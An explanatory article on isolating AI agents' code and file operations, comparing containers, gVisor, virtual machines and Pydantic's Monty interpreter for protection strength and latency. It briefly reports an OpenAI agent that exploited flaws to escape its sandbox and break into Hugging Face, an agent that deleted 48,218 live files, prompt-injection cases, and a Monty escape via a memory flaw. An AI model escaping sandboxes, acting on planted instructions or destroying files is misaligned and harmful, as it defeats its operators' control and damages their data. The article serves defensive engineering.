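# Isolation strength versus speed in sandboxing agent code and file operations

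## Where an agent's actions run and what a sandbox protects

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands and editing files. It often runs code that nobody has read, because the model just wrote it or a script downloaded it from the internet. A sandbox is an environment that limits what this code can read, change or contact, and how many resources it can use. Stronger sandboxes tend to take longer to start and to slow some operations, so developers must decide how much protection the job needs and how much delay is acceptable.

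Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people for *SideKernel*, a paper about a sandbox for Apple computers. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from the author's professional network, a startup community in Zurich and student forums at Georgia Tech, and Prasakis treats the figure as anecdotal.

### One action through the agent loop

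The harness is the program that calls the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness sends the model a prompt containing this request, the harness's own instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its inputs. Here the tool is the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. The call gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the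 model produces a message for the user.

The model never runs anything itself. It "actually only proposes a tool call", as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) write in *From model to agent*, which describes the loop OpenAI hosts for its customers. Protection can therefore go between the proposal and its execution. In the hosted service, OpenAI's software forwards each command to an isolated workspace on OpenAI's machines. Codex on a laptop runs the command on the same computer that holds the user's documents. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so an agent can act inside the sandbox at one step and outside it at the next.

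### What happens when a program reads a file

When the harness starts `cat`, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory that other programs cannot ordinarily read. The process cannot access the disk directly. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and the network for every program. Each request to the kernel is a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". `cat` makes one system call to open README.md, and the kernel checks whether the user account running the process may read it. `cat` then makes further calls to fetch the contents and pass them to the output, where the harness collects them.

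Without a sandbox, an agent's command runs with the permissions of whoever started the agent. The kernel checks the account's permissions, not whether a person or a model wrote the command, so the command can open any file that user can, including one that contains passwords. The kernel itself can access even more. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024), from the open-source sandboxing project gVisor, gives examples that include the user's other files, the browser history and the computer's network. Code that takes control of the kernel gains access to all of these.

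A virtual machine is a computer simulated with the processor's help. It has its own kernel, separate from the kernel of the host, which is the machine and programs that the sandbox is meant to protect. A supervising program, the hypervisor, coordinates the two kernels, according to gVisor's introduction for security researchers. If `cat` runs in a virtual machine, its system calls go to the inner kernel, which looks for README.md on a virtual disk. That disk may be a file on the host, in which case the software running the virtual machine uses a system call to have the host's kernel read it. gVisor's *Security Model* uses this example to show that such a boundary removes direct contact with the host but leaves some indirect contact. The program inside can cause a read on the host, but it cannot control the details of the host's system call.

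### Three places to run an action

With in-process execution, the agent's code runs in the same operating-system process as the harness. The harness includes an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a particular language, and passes the agent's code to it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a JavaScript interpreter. By default, code in this interpreter can calculate, store values and print messages, but can't access the host's files, network, shell or clock. The developer then gives it specific abilities. In *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox*, Lovell (2026) contrasts this with the usual sandbox, which starts as something like a whole computer, from which the developer removes abilities.

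A virtual file system is software that handles file operations itself, using memory, a database or selected real folders. One example is just-bash, a simulated shell that keeps its files in memory. An agent can write "Hello" to a file there and print it with `cat` without writing anything to disk. The default in LangChain's *Backends*, the part of its software that stores an agent's files, similarly keeps files in the saved state of one conversation, where other conversations cannot access them. This default suits notes and long outputs that the agent sets aside, but it has no tool for running shell commands, so an agent cannot use it to install packages or run a project's tests.

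A separate sandbox provides real processes and real files inside its own operating-system boundary. The boundary may be a set of kernel rules around a process, a virtual machine, or a container, which is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that run every command inside a container, so that the host's files are never directly exposed. OpenAI's hosted service sends only the commands into the container, while the set-ups that Anthropic describes in its guide *Securely deploying AI agents* run the whole agent program inside the boundary.

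A system can combine these arrangements. LangChain's interpreter can optionally give its code functions for working with the agent's file storage. If that storage is virtual, a script can read a folder of reports, add up their figures and write a summary without accessing a real disk. Monty, an in-process interpreter for a subset of Python, can make real folders available at virtual paths, either read-only or with all changes kept in memory. Willison (2026) had an AI agent review Monty and, in *pydantic-monty investigation*, described it as useful mainly for transforming data and working with a few trusted tools or a virtual file system.

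Carelessly connecting an interpreter to file storage can undo its protection, even when the interpreter works as designed. If a developer points LangChain's file storage at the real disk with path restrictions off and then turns on the interpreter's file functions, the agent's code can read, write and delete files on the host. According to LangChain, its file permissions and requests for human approval do not apply to those functions.

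### Four kinds of protection

"Isolation" covers several protections, and a setup can provide one without another. One is secrecy of host data, which means that the agent's code cannot obtain passwords, keys or private documents it should not read. To leak data to an outsider, the code has to read it and then send it somewhere, and a sandbox can block either step. Prasakis gives a sandbox two sides. The host-facing side protects the host's programs and the files the user has not shared. The network-facing side keeps the shared files from leaking and protects outsiders from the agent. A sandbox that contains a project folder and has unrestricted internet access protects the host but still lets the agent's code send the project files to an outsider.

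Integrity means that the code cannot alter or delete host files it should leave alone. Read-only access to a folder protects integrity but not secrecy, though people can easily assume it protects both. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, because developers often leave keys and passwords in its files.

Availability means that the agent's code does not crash the host or use up its memory, processor time or disk. A sandbox can isolate files strongly without protecting availability. gVisor, for example, puts a second, purpose-built kernel between the code and the host, but according to its *Security Model* it relies on the host's limits to prevent resource exhaustion.

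When several customers share a service, one customer's code must not read or change another's work, or starve it of resources. gVisor (2019) gives the example of a cloud company that runs containers for different customers, where a sandbox has to keep untrusted code away from both the host's kernel and other customers' containers. Even a strong sandbox doesn't protect customers from each other if they share it, so gVisor recommends separate sandboxes for different customers' workloads.

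### Mistakes, planted instructions and hostile users

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a September 2026 report based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, describes a developer who told a coding agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folder links that led back to the originals. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the local version history that might have restored them. A fairly simple boundary that made the original folders read-only to the agent's commands would have prevented the loss.

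Another source of harm is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent will read. In the README example, the harness appends the file's contents to the prompt, so whoever wrote the file has written part of the model's input. Anthropic notes that if the file contains unusual instructions, the agent might incorporate them into its actions. Lovell calls the problem unsolved and gives the example of a wedding-planning agent that reads contracts, RSVPs and a private budget, and can email vendors. One hostile RSVP could lead it to look up the budget and send a vendor "approved" changes. This attack breaks no boundary, because the agent uses only abilities its owner gave it. Lovell cites a rule from Meta that an agent should have no more than two of the following: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the power to change things or communicate externally.

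A hostile user of a shared service is harder to defend against, because they can choose the code, study how the sandbox works and try many times to reach the host or other customers' data.

How strong a memory limit needs to be depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a light sandbox for agents on developers' own machines. The sandbox watches the usual system calls by which a process obtains memory, keeps a running total and terminates the process if the total goes too high. This works when an agent writes a script that accidentally loads far too much data. Wang and Zheng judge the limit sufficient for "trusted-but-buggy code" but say that the kernel's own resource controls remain stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. Their threat model excludes such deliberate exhaustion, along with kernel flaws. That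 is reasonable on a laptop, where the user has little motive to crash the machine, but on a shared service the same limit could let one customer take the service down for the others. Where hostile customers share a system, LangChain similarly advises users of its interpreter to also run the agents in separate processes or containers.

A well-meaning user is not enough reason to choose a weak boundary, because an agent that is good at finding flaws can severely test a boundary even when no user is hostile. Prasakis therefore treats the agent as the adversary, whatever has made it misbehave. One of the paper's examples is an OpenAI agent that found and exploited a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox, then inadvertently broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

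### Attack surface and blast radius

A sandbox's attack surface is all the code and interfaces where a flaw could let sandboxed code escape. Other things being equal, a smaller attack surface makes the boundary less likely to fail.

One partial measure of isolation strength is how many different system calls a sandbox's isolating software makes to the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (*AI Code Sandboxes*, 2026) counted these while running the same Python workload in five sandbox products. The counts ranged from 8 for arrakis, which uses small virtual machines, to 62 for Daytona, which uses containers. Each additional kind of call runs more of the host's kernel code, any of which may contain a flaw.

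A low count of system calls is not enough to judge a sandbox, though. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked which of 14 system features, each associated with a known family of flaws, code in the sandbox could reach. arrakis did worst, with 12, and gVisor did best, with 5, although gVisor had made 41 different system calls in the other test. Code that reaches a feature would still have to exploit a flaw in it to break out. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into one ranking, which seems right given how differently these two rank the sandboxes. Their study covers a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, not separation between customers.

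The other measure of strength is blast radius, which is what a failure of the boundary would expose or damage. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, depicts isolation as a line from the agent's reach, through the sandbox boundary, to a contained blast radius. The size of the blast radius depends largely on what sits next to the sandbox. Code that escapes from an in-process interpreter can reach the harness, whose memory may hold access keys and other users' conversations. An escape from a container exposes much less if the container is on a rented machine with nothing else on it.

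Builders can limit the damage from an attack by moving valuable things farther from the agent, even if they don't strengthen the sandbox. Anthropic suggests keeping access keys in a program outside the agent's environment that adds the key to each approved outgoing request. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's hosted containers work similarly, with the model and the container receiving only placeholders for the secrets. A hijacked agent then has no key to steal. If the program that holds the keys runs on a different machine, code that escapes the sandbox won't find them on the sandbox's host machine either.

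A sandbox can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A virtual machine with a small attack surface is unlikely to fail, but a failure would be ruinous if the server also holds a company's customer records. A thin sandbox on a disposable machine may fail more often but do almost no harm. Both measures concern failures of the boundary, not what the agent may do while the boundary holds. As the gVisor project acknowledges, an attacker who takes over a program inside a gVisor sandbox still has access to whatever the sandbox may reach. Similarly, the wedding agent could still send its email to the vendor from inside the strongest virtual machine available.

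## How much time isolation adds to an agent's task

The delay that a sandbox adds to a task depends on how often the agent creates and crosses the boundary, as well as on how strong the boundary is. A simple formula separates the costs:

total time = sandbox creation + the sum over all steps of (model time + dispatch + execution time × slowdown)

Sandbox creation is the time it takes to get a working sandbox. Model time is the wait for the model's reply at one step. Dispatch is the time it takes to send a command to the sandbox and get its output back. Execution time is how long the command would run without a sandbox. The slowdown is the factor by which the sandbox multiplies execution time, so 1 means no effect.

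*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports real values for some of these terms. It describes a design for running nine agents at a healthcare technology company inside gVisor, which adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes sequential file reads about 20–40% slower, a slowdown factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Maiti considers both delays acceptable because each model reply takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

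### A task of 40 steps

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and waits three seconds for the model at each one, for a total of 120 seconds of model time. The example leaves out the commands' own running time to show only what the sandbox adds. This task is long but plausible, given that *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 7 to 36.9 steps and 21.5 to 95.4 seconds per task on three sets of coding problems.

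The sandbox timings come from *Comparison to Alternatives*, published by Pydantic, the company that develops Monty. Creating a sandbox at the hosted service Daytona and running one line of code in it took 1.5 seconds. A harness that did this at each of the task's 40 steps would add 60 seconds, lengthening the task by half. Keeping one sandbox for the whole task would add about 3 seconds in total, with 1.5 seconds for the first step and about 40 milliseconds for each later command. Monty takes its interpreters from a pool started in advance and would add about 2 milliseconds over the 40 steps, or about 30 milliseconds if every step began a new session.

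Keeping the remote sandbox saves 57 seconds, and replacing it with the Monty interpreter saves only 3 more. Few users would notice 3 seconds in a two-minute task, and the remote sandbox can run full Python with any library, which Monty can't.

Wang and Zheng argue that the overhead of setting up a container or small virtual machine can be too high for one 50-millisecond Python run. Pydantic reports that Docker takes 195 milliseconds to start a container, about four times as long as such a command takes to run. But if the user has just waited three seconds for the model to write the command, the container adds only about 6% to the wait.

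The delay a sandbox adds to each operation matters much more when no model call comes between operations. Suppose the model takes three seconds to write a program that reads 10,000 small files, and the program then runs by itself. If the sandbox adds one millisecond to each read, the program takes 10 seconds longer, whereas adding one millisecond to each command in the 40-step task would add only 0.04 seconds. If the harness instead requested each file from the remote sandbox with a separate 40-millisecond command, the requests would take 400 seconds. The harness should therefore send the whole program into the sandbox, so that it incurs the dispatch delay only once.

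Maiti's judgement about gVisor depends on the same condition. An extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per connection is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply, but a program that opened 10,000 connections one after another would take 20 to 50 seconds longer.

Faster models also make isolation delays a larger share of an agent's task time. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes OpenAI's move from models producing about 65 tokens (pieces of text) per second to one producing nearly 1,000. Delays in OpenAI's request handling, which had been hard to notice with slower models, then limited the agent's speed, and removing them made agent loops up to 40% faster. If the three-second replies in the example shrank in the same proportion as token generation time, 40 of them would take about 8 seconds. The kept sandbox's 3 seconds would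 then equal more than a third of the model time, and a new sandbox at every step would take more than seven times as long as the model.

### How to read Pydantic's comparison table

Pydantic's figures also show how much a benchmark depends on when timing starts. The timings below come from *Monty*, Pydantic's introduction to the project. The "new sandbox" column gives the time from requesting a sandbox to getting the result of 1 + 1. The next column gives the time to run ten commands in an existing sandbox.

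| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | What happens during the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms | The harness takes a waiting worker from a pool |
| Python in WebAssembly, run by wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms | wasmtime loads a copy of Python compiled in advance |
| Docker on the same computer | 195 ms | 700 ms | Docker starts a container from an image already on disk |
| Daytona, a remote service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | The service creates a sandbox and runs the first command |
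| Pyodide | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | A JavaScript program loads Python compiled to WebAssembly |

WebAssembly is a compact code format that runs inside its own restricted environment. A container image is the package of files Docker uses to start a container.

Monty's 0.80 milliseconds is a warm measurement, taken with the worker already running. The other rows are cold starts, in which the sandbox did not yet exist. When Pydantic also timed the creation of Monty's pool, the figure rose to 4.5 milliseconds, which reduces Monty's speed advantage over Docker from about 240 times to about 43 times. Operators can also start containers in advance, but the table has no row for that case.

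Even a warm start time depends on how long the pool has been idle. Pydantic let the pool sit for a second before each test, as it would while an agent waits for its model, and measured 0.77 milliseconds. Without the pause, the same request took 0.04 milliseconds because the worker's data was still in the processor's cache. Pydantic used the slower, more realistic number in its table. In February, *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) quoted Pydantic's earlier promise of start-up in "single digit microseconds" for an interpreter embedded in the agent. The later test measured a round trip to a separate worker process, so the two figures do not show that Monty became slower.

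Preparation can change how the sandboxes in the table rank. Python under wasmtime starts in 16 milliseconds if it was compiled beforehand, in about 95 if wasmtime uses its cache, and in about 340 if wasmtime compiles it from scratch, which is slower than Docker's 195. Docker's figure also assumes preparation, since the small Python image was already on the computer. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container took 17.4 seconds to become ready when its image had to come over the network and included large data-analysis and machine-learning packages. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 of those seconds.

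The ten-command column mostly measures whether Python stays running between commands. Monty keeps its session, so each command can use the variables that earlier ones created. The other set-ups in the test had no persistent session, so Pydantic re-ran all the earlier commands before each new one. These set-ups executed 55 commands instead of 10, and most also restarted Python ten times.

In Pydantic's tests without a sandbox, ten commands took 0.3 milliseconds in one running Python interpreter, while the replayed programs took about 180 milliseconds in ten separate Python processes. This 600-fold difference arose without any isolation. Monty's 0.40 milliseconds is close to the unprotected interpreter's time, and wasmtime's 180 matches that of the unprotected processes. A developer who kept one Python process running inside a Docker container could avoid most of the 700 milliseconds in Docker's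 row.

Daytona's 1,500 milliseconds is a single measurement from London with default settings. Pydantic later repeated the test from data centres in London and Virginia, where creating a sandbox took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds and the first command took 0.45 to 1 second. Pydantic estimates that the network explains at most about 200 milliseconds of the original figure. Daytona advertises creation in under 90 milliseconds, which Pydantic could not reproduce. The original figure is good enough to show roughly how much time isolation adds in the 40-step example, but it is weak evidence about remote services in general.

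Start time is also a poor guide to how fast code runs afterwards. *Lumos* (2025) compared WebAssembly with containers for small functions on servers. From a cold start, WebAssembly compiled in advance took up to 16% less time than containers, but once both were warm it took up to 1.1 times as long. When the runtime interpreted the WebAssembly code instead, warm functions ran up to 55 times slower than in containers. The faster cold start might help an agent that runs one short script, but the slowdown would matter more for one that processes data for several minutes.

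### How much of a task is execution

Published measurements of agents show how much of their time a slower sandbox could affect. If execution takes up a fraction *f* of a task and a new sandbox makes execution take *s* times as long, the task grows by *f* × (*s* − 1) of its original length. If everything an agent executes ran 40% slower, the top of Maiti's range for file reads, a task with 2% execution would take less than 1% longer, while one with 90% execution would take 36% longer.

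Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the lowest execution shares in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They gave models a Docker container for answering mathematics and science questions, working through long documents and following detailed writing instructions. Execution took 1.9–3.5% of the total time across four models. Much of the work was short calculations and text searches, which finish quickly. The researchers also ran 64 queries at once on one machine, which probably lengthened the wait for the models and so made the execution share smaller.

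Coding agents spend more time on execution because they run test suites and install packages. Choi and colleagues ran agents on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, and found that shell commands took 39% of the time on coding tasks. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code with smaller models on their own graphics processors. They found that tools took 2–4% of the time on one set of data-analysis tasks and up to about 18% on software engineering.

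The same study found its highest share, 28.7%, on general assistant tasks, where the agent often searched the web or launched helper agents. A faster sandbox would do little for those tasks, since the delay comes from distant websites. Yuan and colleagues also count a helper agent's whole run as part of the tool call that launched it, so some of this "tool" time is probably model time. Choi and colleagues, who separate waiting from local work, found that outside services took 49% of the time in their web-search tasks and local processing only 10.5%.

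Some agents spend most of their time outside the model. Chang, Zhou and colleagues measured ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). In five of them, parts other than the language model took the largest share of the time or a share comparable to the model's. An agent that operated a graphical desktop spent over 70% of its time in the desktop sandbox, and an automated research agent spent 90% of its time running experiments. For the research agent, even a small slowdown in running experiments would matter more than a few seconds spent creating the sandbox.

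These shares also depend on the speed of the model and the hardware. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), a better graphics processor reduced the model's share of one agent's time from about 88% to 77%, leaving more for the tools. Choi and colleagues replayed recorded coding tasks and found that increasing the processor cores from two to eight cut the time per task by a factor of 1.88 when the model replied at its original speed. When they artificially slowed the replies to take three times as long, the extra cores cut the time by a factor of only 1.09.

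A test suite takes time to run anywhere, so a large execution share does not mean that isolation adds much time. Start-up time is easier to attribute to the sandbox. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 runs of coding tasks, each in its own container, and measured start-up separately from tool use. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, running tools took 13–24%, and the model took 40–45%.

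That start-up share is far above what Pydantic's 195 milliseconds for Docker would suggest, mainly because Podman, the container software, had to adjust the ownership of the files in the images before each run. This step dominated the start-up time, which excluded downloads, and took longer for larger images. The images in *AgentCgroup* held 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes, while Pydantic's Docker test used one of about 50 megabytes. Developers who see similar start-up times should check their images before considering a weaker boundary.

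They can also postpone creating the container. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, the harness ran inside the container, so the model couldn't start until the container was ready. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes moving the harness out and creating a container only when the model issues a command to run something. The median wait for the first piece of the model's reply fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%. Sessions that never run code skip the wait for a container, but those that do still wait for one later, so their total task time may not fall as much.

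### Memory limits how many sandboxes can run

Memory often decides how many sandboxes fit on one machine, though the time formula doesn't include it. The boundary itself may need very little. Pydantic says a Monty worker uses about 2 megabytes plus whatever its code needs. Cheng and colleagues' containers each used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at their peak, so 512 of them took up only 5% of the memory on a 2-terabyte server.

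Coding agents need much more memory because of the programs they run. In the tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded, each container used about 185 megabytes before any heavy work began, mostly for the harness running inside it. Tests and package installations could push this to between 2 and 4 gigabytes. At those peaks, a machine with 128 gigabytes could hold only 32 to 64 agents, although they would use less than 36% of its processor capacity. Chang and colleagues found a median peak of about 0.8 gigabytes per sandbox and a maximum of 28, reached while agents compiled and tested software. Lighter isolation would barely change these figures, since a compiler needs its memory wherever it runs.

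The peaks are also brief, which makes it hard to choose a memory limit. One task in *AgentCgroup* averaged 264 megabytes but jumped to 4,060 megabytes for a second or two. Zheng and colleagues calculate that reserving enough for the peak would leave over 90% of the memory unused. If the operator sets the limit near the average, the kernel may kill the agent during a burst and destroy its work.

Keeping one sandbox for the whole task, which saved almost a minute in the 40-step example, therefore keeps memory in use while the model generates its next response. Customers of hosted services may also pay for that time. Chang and colleagues note that charges for a dedicated sandbox continue while it waits for the model. They estimate that sandbox charges made up over 99% of the cost of each request to the automated research agent, whose experiments needed containers with GPUs.

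## Interpreters built into the agent's own program

The quickest way for a harness written in Python to run a model's code is `exec`, a built-in function that runs text as a program. The related function `eval` evaluates a single expression. Pydantic measured about 0.1 milliseconds to evaluate 1 + 1 inside a running program, and about 30 milliseconds to start a new Python process and evaluate it there.

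`exec` puts no boundary between the agent's code and the harness. The code can open any file that the harness can open, use the harness's network connection and read access keys from its memory. It can also stop the harness by accident, since code that never finishes blocks the harness and a serious crash ends both. If one harness serves several users, they may all lose their work.

### Why removing features from Python fails

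*Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's account of building a small sandbox, describes removing Python's dangerous functions, such as the one that loads modules, to make code safe to run as a common mistake. Python lets a program examine its own objects and internals while it runs, and code can use that ability to recover what the developer removed.

Pysandbox tried to confine code inside the standard Python interpreter, but its developer eventually concluded that this was "the wrong design". Python's self-inspection features offered too many ways to escape. The sandbox also needed the whole core of Python to be free of flaws, and that was too much code to check. Two folders of Python 3.4's source alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

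*Running Untrusted Python Code* therefore leaves Python intact and runs it in a separate process, where the kernel blocks most system calls. Code in that process may recover a function for deleting files, but the kernel won't carry out the deletion. Pydantic instead wrote a new interpreter, Monty, without the dangerous operations.

### How Monty runs a program

Pydantic wrote Monty in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors. An example in Pydantic's documentation asks how long the energy in a chocolate bar could power a 10-watt light bulb. The model writes a short program that calls `nutrition('chocolate bar')`, a function supplied by the harness, and then converts the kilocalories into hours. Monty handles the program in six steps:

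1. It parses the text, using the parser from a Python code checker called Ruff. If the program contains syntax that Monty doesn't support, Monty rejects it here, before any of it runs.
2. If the developer has turned on type checking, it checks that the program uses `nutrition` correctly, for example that it passes text and not a number.
3. It compiles the program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for Monty's own interpreter.
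4. It runs the bytecode until it reaches the call to `nutrition`.
5. It suspends the program and gives the harness the function's name and the input "chocolate bar".
6. The harness runs its real `nutrition` function and returns 230 kilocalories. Monty resumes the program, which prints an answer of 26.7 hours.

`nutrition` is a host function, which the sandboxed code can call but the harness runs with its own authority. The function could look up the figure in a private database, and the agent's code would receive only the number. Because the program has stopped completely, the harness can inspect the request or wait for a person to approve it. The harness can even store the paused program in a database while a slow tool runs, according to the podcast Talk Python.

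Letting a model write programs like this can also save time, because the model doesn't have to request each tool separately. In Pydantic's launch article, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the weather in London and Paris. It took 12.2 seconds and four model calls with separate tool requests, and 9.1 seconds and two model calls with a program in Monty. Each figure comes from a single run. Most of the time saved comes from calling the model less often, so any sandbox whose code could call the same tools should save a similar amount.

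Writing programs also seems to make models more accurate. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the page for its hosted version of Monty, reports an October 2026 test of eight models on five applications. Writing programs raised the success rate on long tasks for seven of the models, and the eighth already succeeded every time. All eight used fewer tokens, with reductions of 9% to 70%.

### No ambient authority

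Ambient authority is the power a program gets from its surroundings, such as the file permissions of the user who started it. Code run with `exec` has all of the harness's ambient authority, while code run in Monty has almost none. If the developer supplies no files or host functions, code in Monty cannot read a file, open a network connection or start another program.

Pydantic stresses that Monty's interpreter has no operations that perform these actions, rather than having them and blocking them. When a program tries to open a file, Monty suspends it, just as it does for `nutrition`, and a separate component on the host decides what to do. By default the code can read the clock and get random numbers, but the developer can fix their values in advance.

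This design avoids pysandbox's main problem because there is no removed file function for the agent's code to recover. However, the guarantee covers only what Monty's bytecode can express. The interpreter runs with the permissions of an ordinary program, and a flaw that let the agent's code take control of it would give the code those permissions.

### Limits on memory, time and host calls

Code with no access to the host can still use up its memory or run forever. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* describes the limits that a developer can set for each session. The main ones are these:

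| Limit | Default | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | Memory that host functions use, and some overhead of the process |
| Execution time per command | None | Time spent waiting for host functions or compiling the command |
| Depth of nested function calls | 1,000 | Nesting through some built-in functions, which has a lower limit of its own |
| Suspensions per session | 1,000 | The time that each suspension lasts |

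A developer who forgets to set the memory and time limits therefore has little protection against runaway code. Pydantic's hosted service sets them for its customers. On its standard plans, each run gets 50 milliseconds of processor time and each session gets 20 mebibytes (about 21 megabytes) of memory.

The limit on suspensions is needed because Monty stops its clock while a host function runs. Without that limit, a program could run almost indefinitely by repeatedly calling the host. Even with the default limit, a program that made 1,000 calls to a one-second host function would run for about 17 minutes. Monty's time limits also restart with every command, so developers who care about total time have to track it themselves.

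Monty predicts the size of many results before allocating memory, so a request for a trillion-character string fails at once instead of first filling the machine's memory. In May 2026, Willison's AI-assisted review found that the limits on time, memory and nesting appeared to work as advertised.

After a memory or time limit stops a program, Monty's internal data may be inconsistent. Pydantic tells developers to discard the session, but Monty doesn't do this automatically. If the session stays in use, a later command may appear to succeed on corrupted data.

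### What Monty's Python lacks

Monty's largest gap is its lack of third-party packages. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, Monty has no place to install them, so an agent can't use the usual Python libraries for data analysis or machine learning. Many of those libraries contain compiled code that runs directly on the processor. Monty doesn't let sandboxed code call compiled code, which could act on the host without going through the interpreter.

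Monty also includes only part of Python's standard library. A program can work with dates, JSON and CSV data, but it can't import the standard modules for logging or enumerations. Pydantic deliberately left out the modules for network connections and for starting processes, because they would breach the sandbox. Monty's support for Python's syntax has grown quickly. In February it didn't support classes, and by November it supported simple ones, though it still rejected generator functions and the `del` statement.

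Willison argued in February that such gaps aren't a problem for agents, because a model can read the error message and try again with a different approach. This works, but every retry needs another model call. At three seconds per call, one retry takes twice as long as creating a remote Daytona sandbox with full Python. Monty's fast start therefore saves time only if the model usually writes programs that fit the subset.

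Developers can fill some gaps by exposing a library through host functions. One of Pydantic's examples collects prices from AI companies' websites. Its host functions let the agent open pages in a browser and search them with Beautiful Soup, a Python library for reading web pages. A library exposed this way runs outside the sandbox and processes whatever text the agent's code passes to it. A flaw in the library could give that code a way into the harness, so each exposed library adds to the attack surface.

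### How a host function can expose the whole disk

Suppose a developer wants an agent to summarise the reports in one folder and gives it a host function, `read_file`, that returns the contents of any path it's given. An instruction planted in one of the reports could lead the agent to request a password file. Monty would suspend the program and pass the request to the harness, as Pydantic designed it to. The harness would open the file with its own permissions and return the passwords.

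Everything in this example works as designed, but the developer has given the agent every file that the harness can read, which may be most of the disk. Pydantic warns about functions that read any path or fetch any web address. It guarantees that sandboxed code can reach only what the developer supplies, but it can't guarantee that this access is safe.

The same function would expose less inside a container, where it could access only the container's files. Host functions always run outside Monty's boundary, with all of the harness's permissions. An agent in a container that holds only the reports could therefore be safer than an agent in Monty with `read_file`.

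A narrower function avoids the problem. Pydantic's documentation includes `get_price`, which looks up a product code's price in a fixed list. A hijacked agent could use it only to learn prices. The developer in the example could write a function that accepts a report's name and checks it against a list, or use one of Monty's file mounts, which limit access to a chosen folder.

Monty also lets developers give the agent access to an object with a list of permitted actions. In Pydantic's example, the agent may withdraw money from an account but may not close it. The list doesn't restrict the amount, and the example's withdrawal function subtracts whatever number it receives, so the agent could overdraw the account. The developer still has to check every value that comes out of the sandbox.

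### Paying people to break out

Pydantic tested Monty by offering money to anyone who could escape from it. In the first round, which began in April 2026, participants sent Python code to a public server that ran it in Monty with no other sandbox around it. The server held one secret in a file and another in an environment variable. Pydantic offered $5,000 for reading either secret through a flaw in Monty, smaller sums for lesser flaws, and nothing for crashing Monty. The rules forbade overloading the server, deceiving staff or slipping a vulnerability into Monty's code.

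Owen Kwan, a security researcher at Veria Labs, won in less than 48 hours by taking control of the process and reading the environment variable. About 650 internet addresses sent almost 1.5 million requests during the round. Pydantic traced the break-in to a memory-safety flaw in which Monty kept using memory it had already released.

Rust normally prevents such flaws, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for checking it by hand. Pydantic had done this in a few places, partly because the safe alternatives would have made Monty slower. A fault in Monty's memory clean-up broke an assumption that the unsafe code relied on. Pydantic believes that without the unsafe code, the same fault would probably have caused only a crash.

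Participants also found a mistake in the software Pydantic had built around Monty for the contest. Code in one request could save a file to the server's imitation file system, where code in other requests could read it. Someone saved a false secret there, and several people mistook it for the real one. Pydantic paid $300 to Stanislav Fort of AISLE, the first to report a weakness in that file system. Pydantic blamed a confusing interface that even its creator had misused. Other developers could easily make similar mistakes when they connect Monty to their applications.

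Pydantic fixed the flaws and rechecked its unsafe code. In *Hack Monty 2*, Colvin (2026) then announced a second round with a $10,000 prize, which Pydantic funded with Hugging Face and Prefect, which both use Monty in their products. The round ran from the end of May until August. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped or read a secret, though participants reported crashes and problems with the resource limits.

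The third round, in August, offered up to $20,000. Each participant's code ran in its own worker process on a remote service, again with no second sandbox, and Pydantic's *Hack Monty* lists a memory limit of 10 mebibytes per session. This round added rewards for crashing the server around Monty or escaping from a mounted folder. In November, Pydantic's product page mentioned that the round had run through August but gave no result. Pydantic released a stable version after the round, as planned, which suggests that the round revealed no flaw Pydantic couldn't fix but doesn't show whether anyone escaped.

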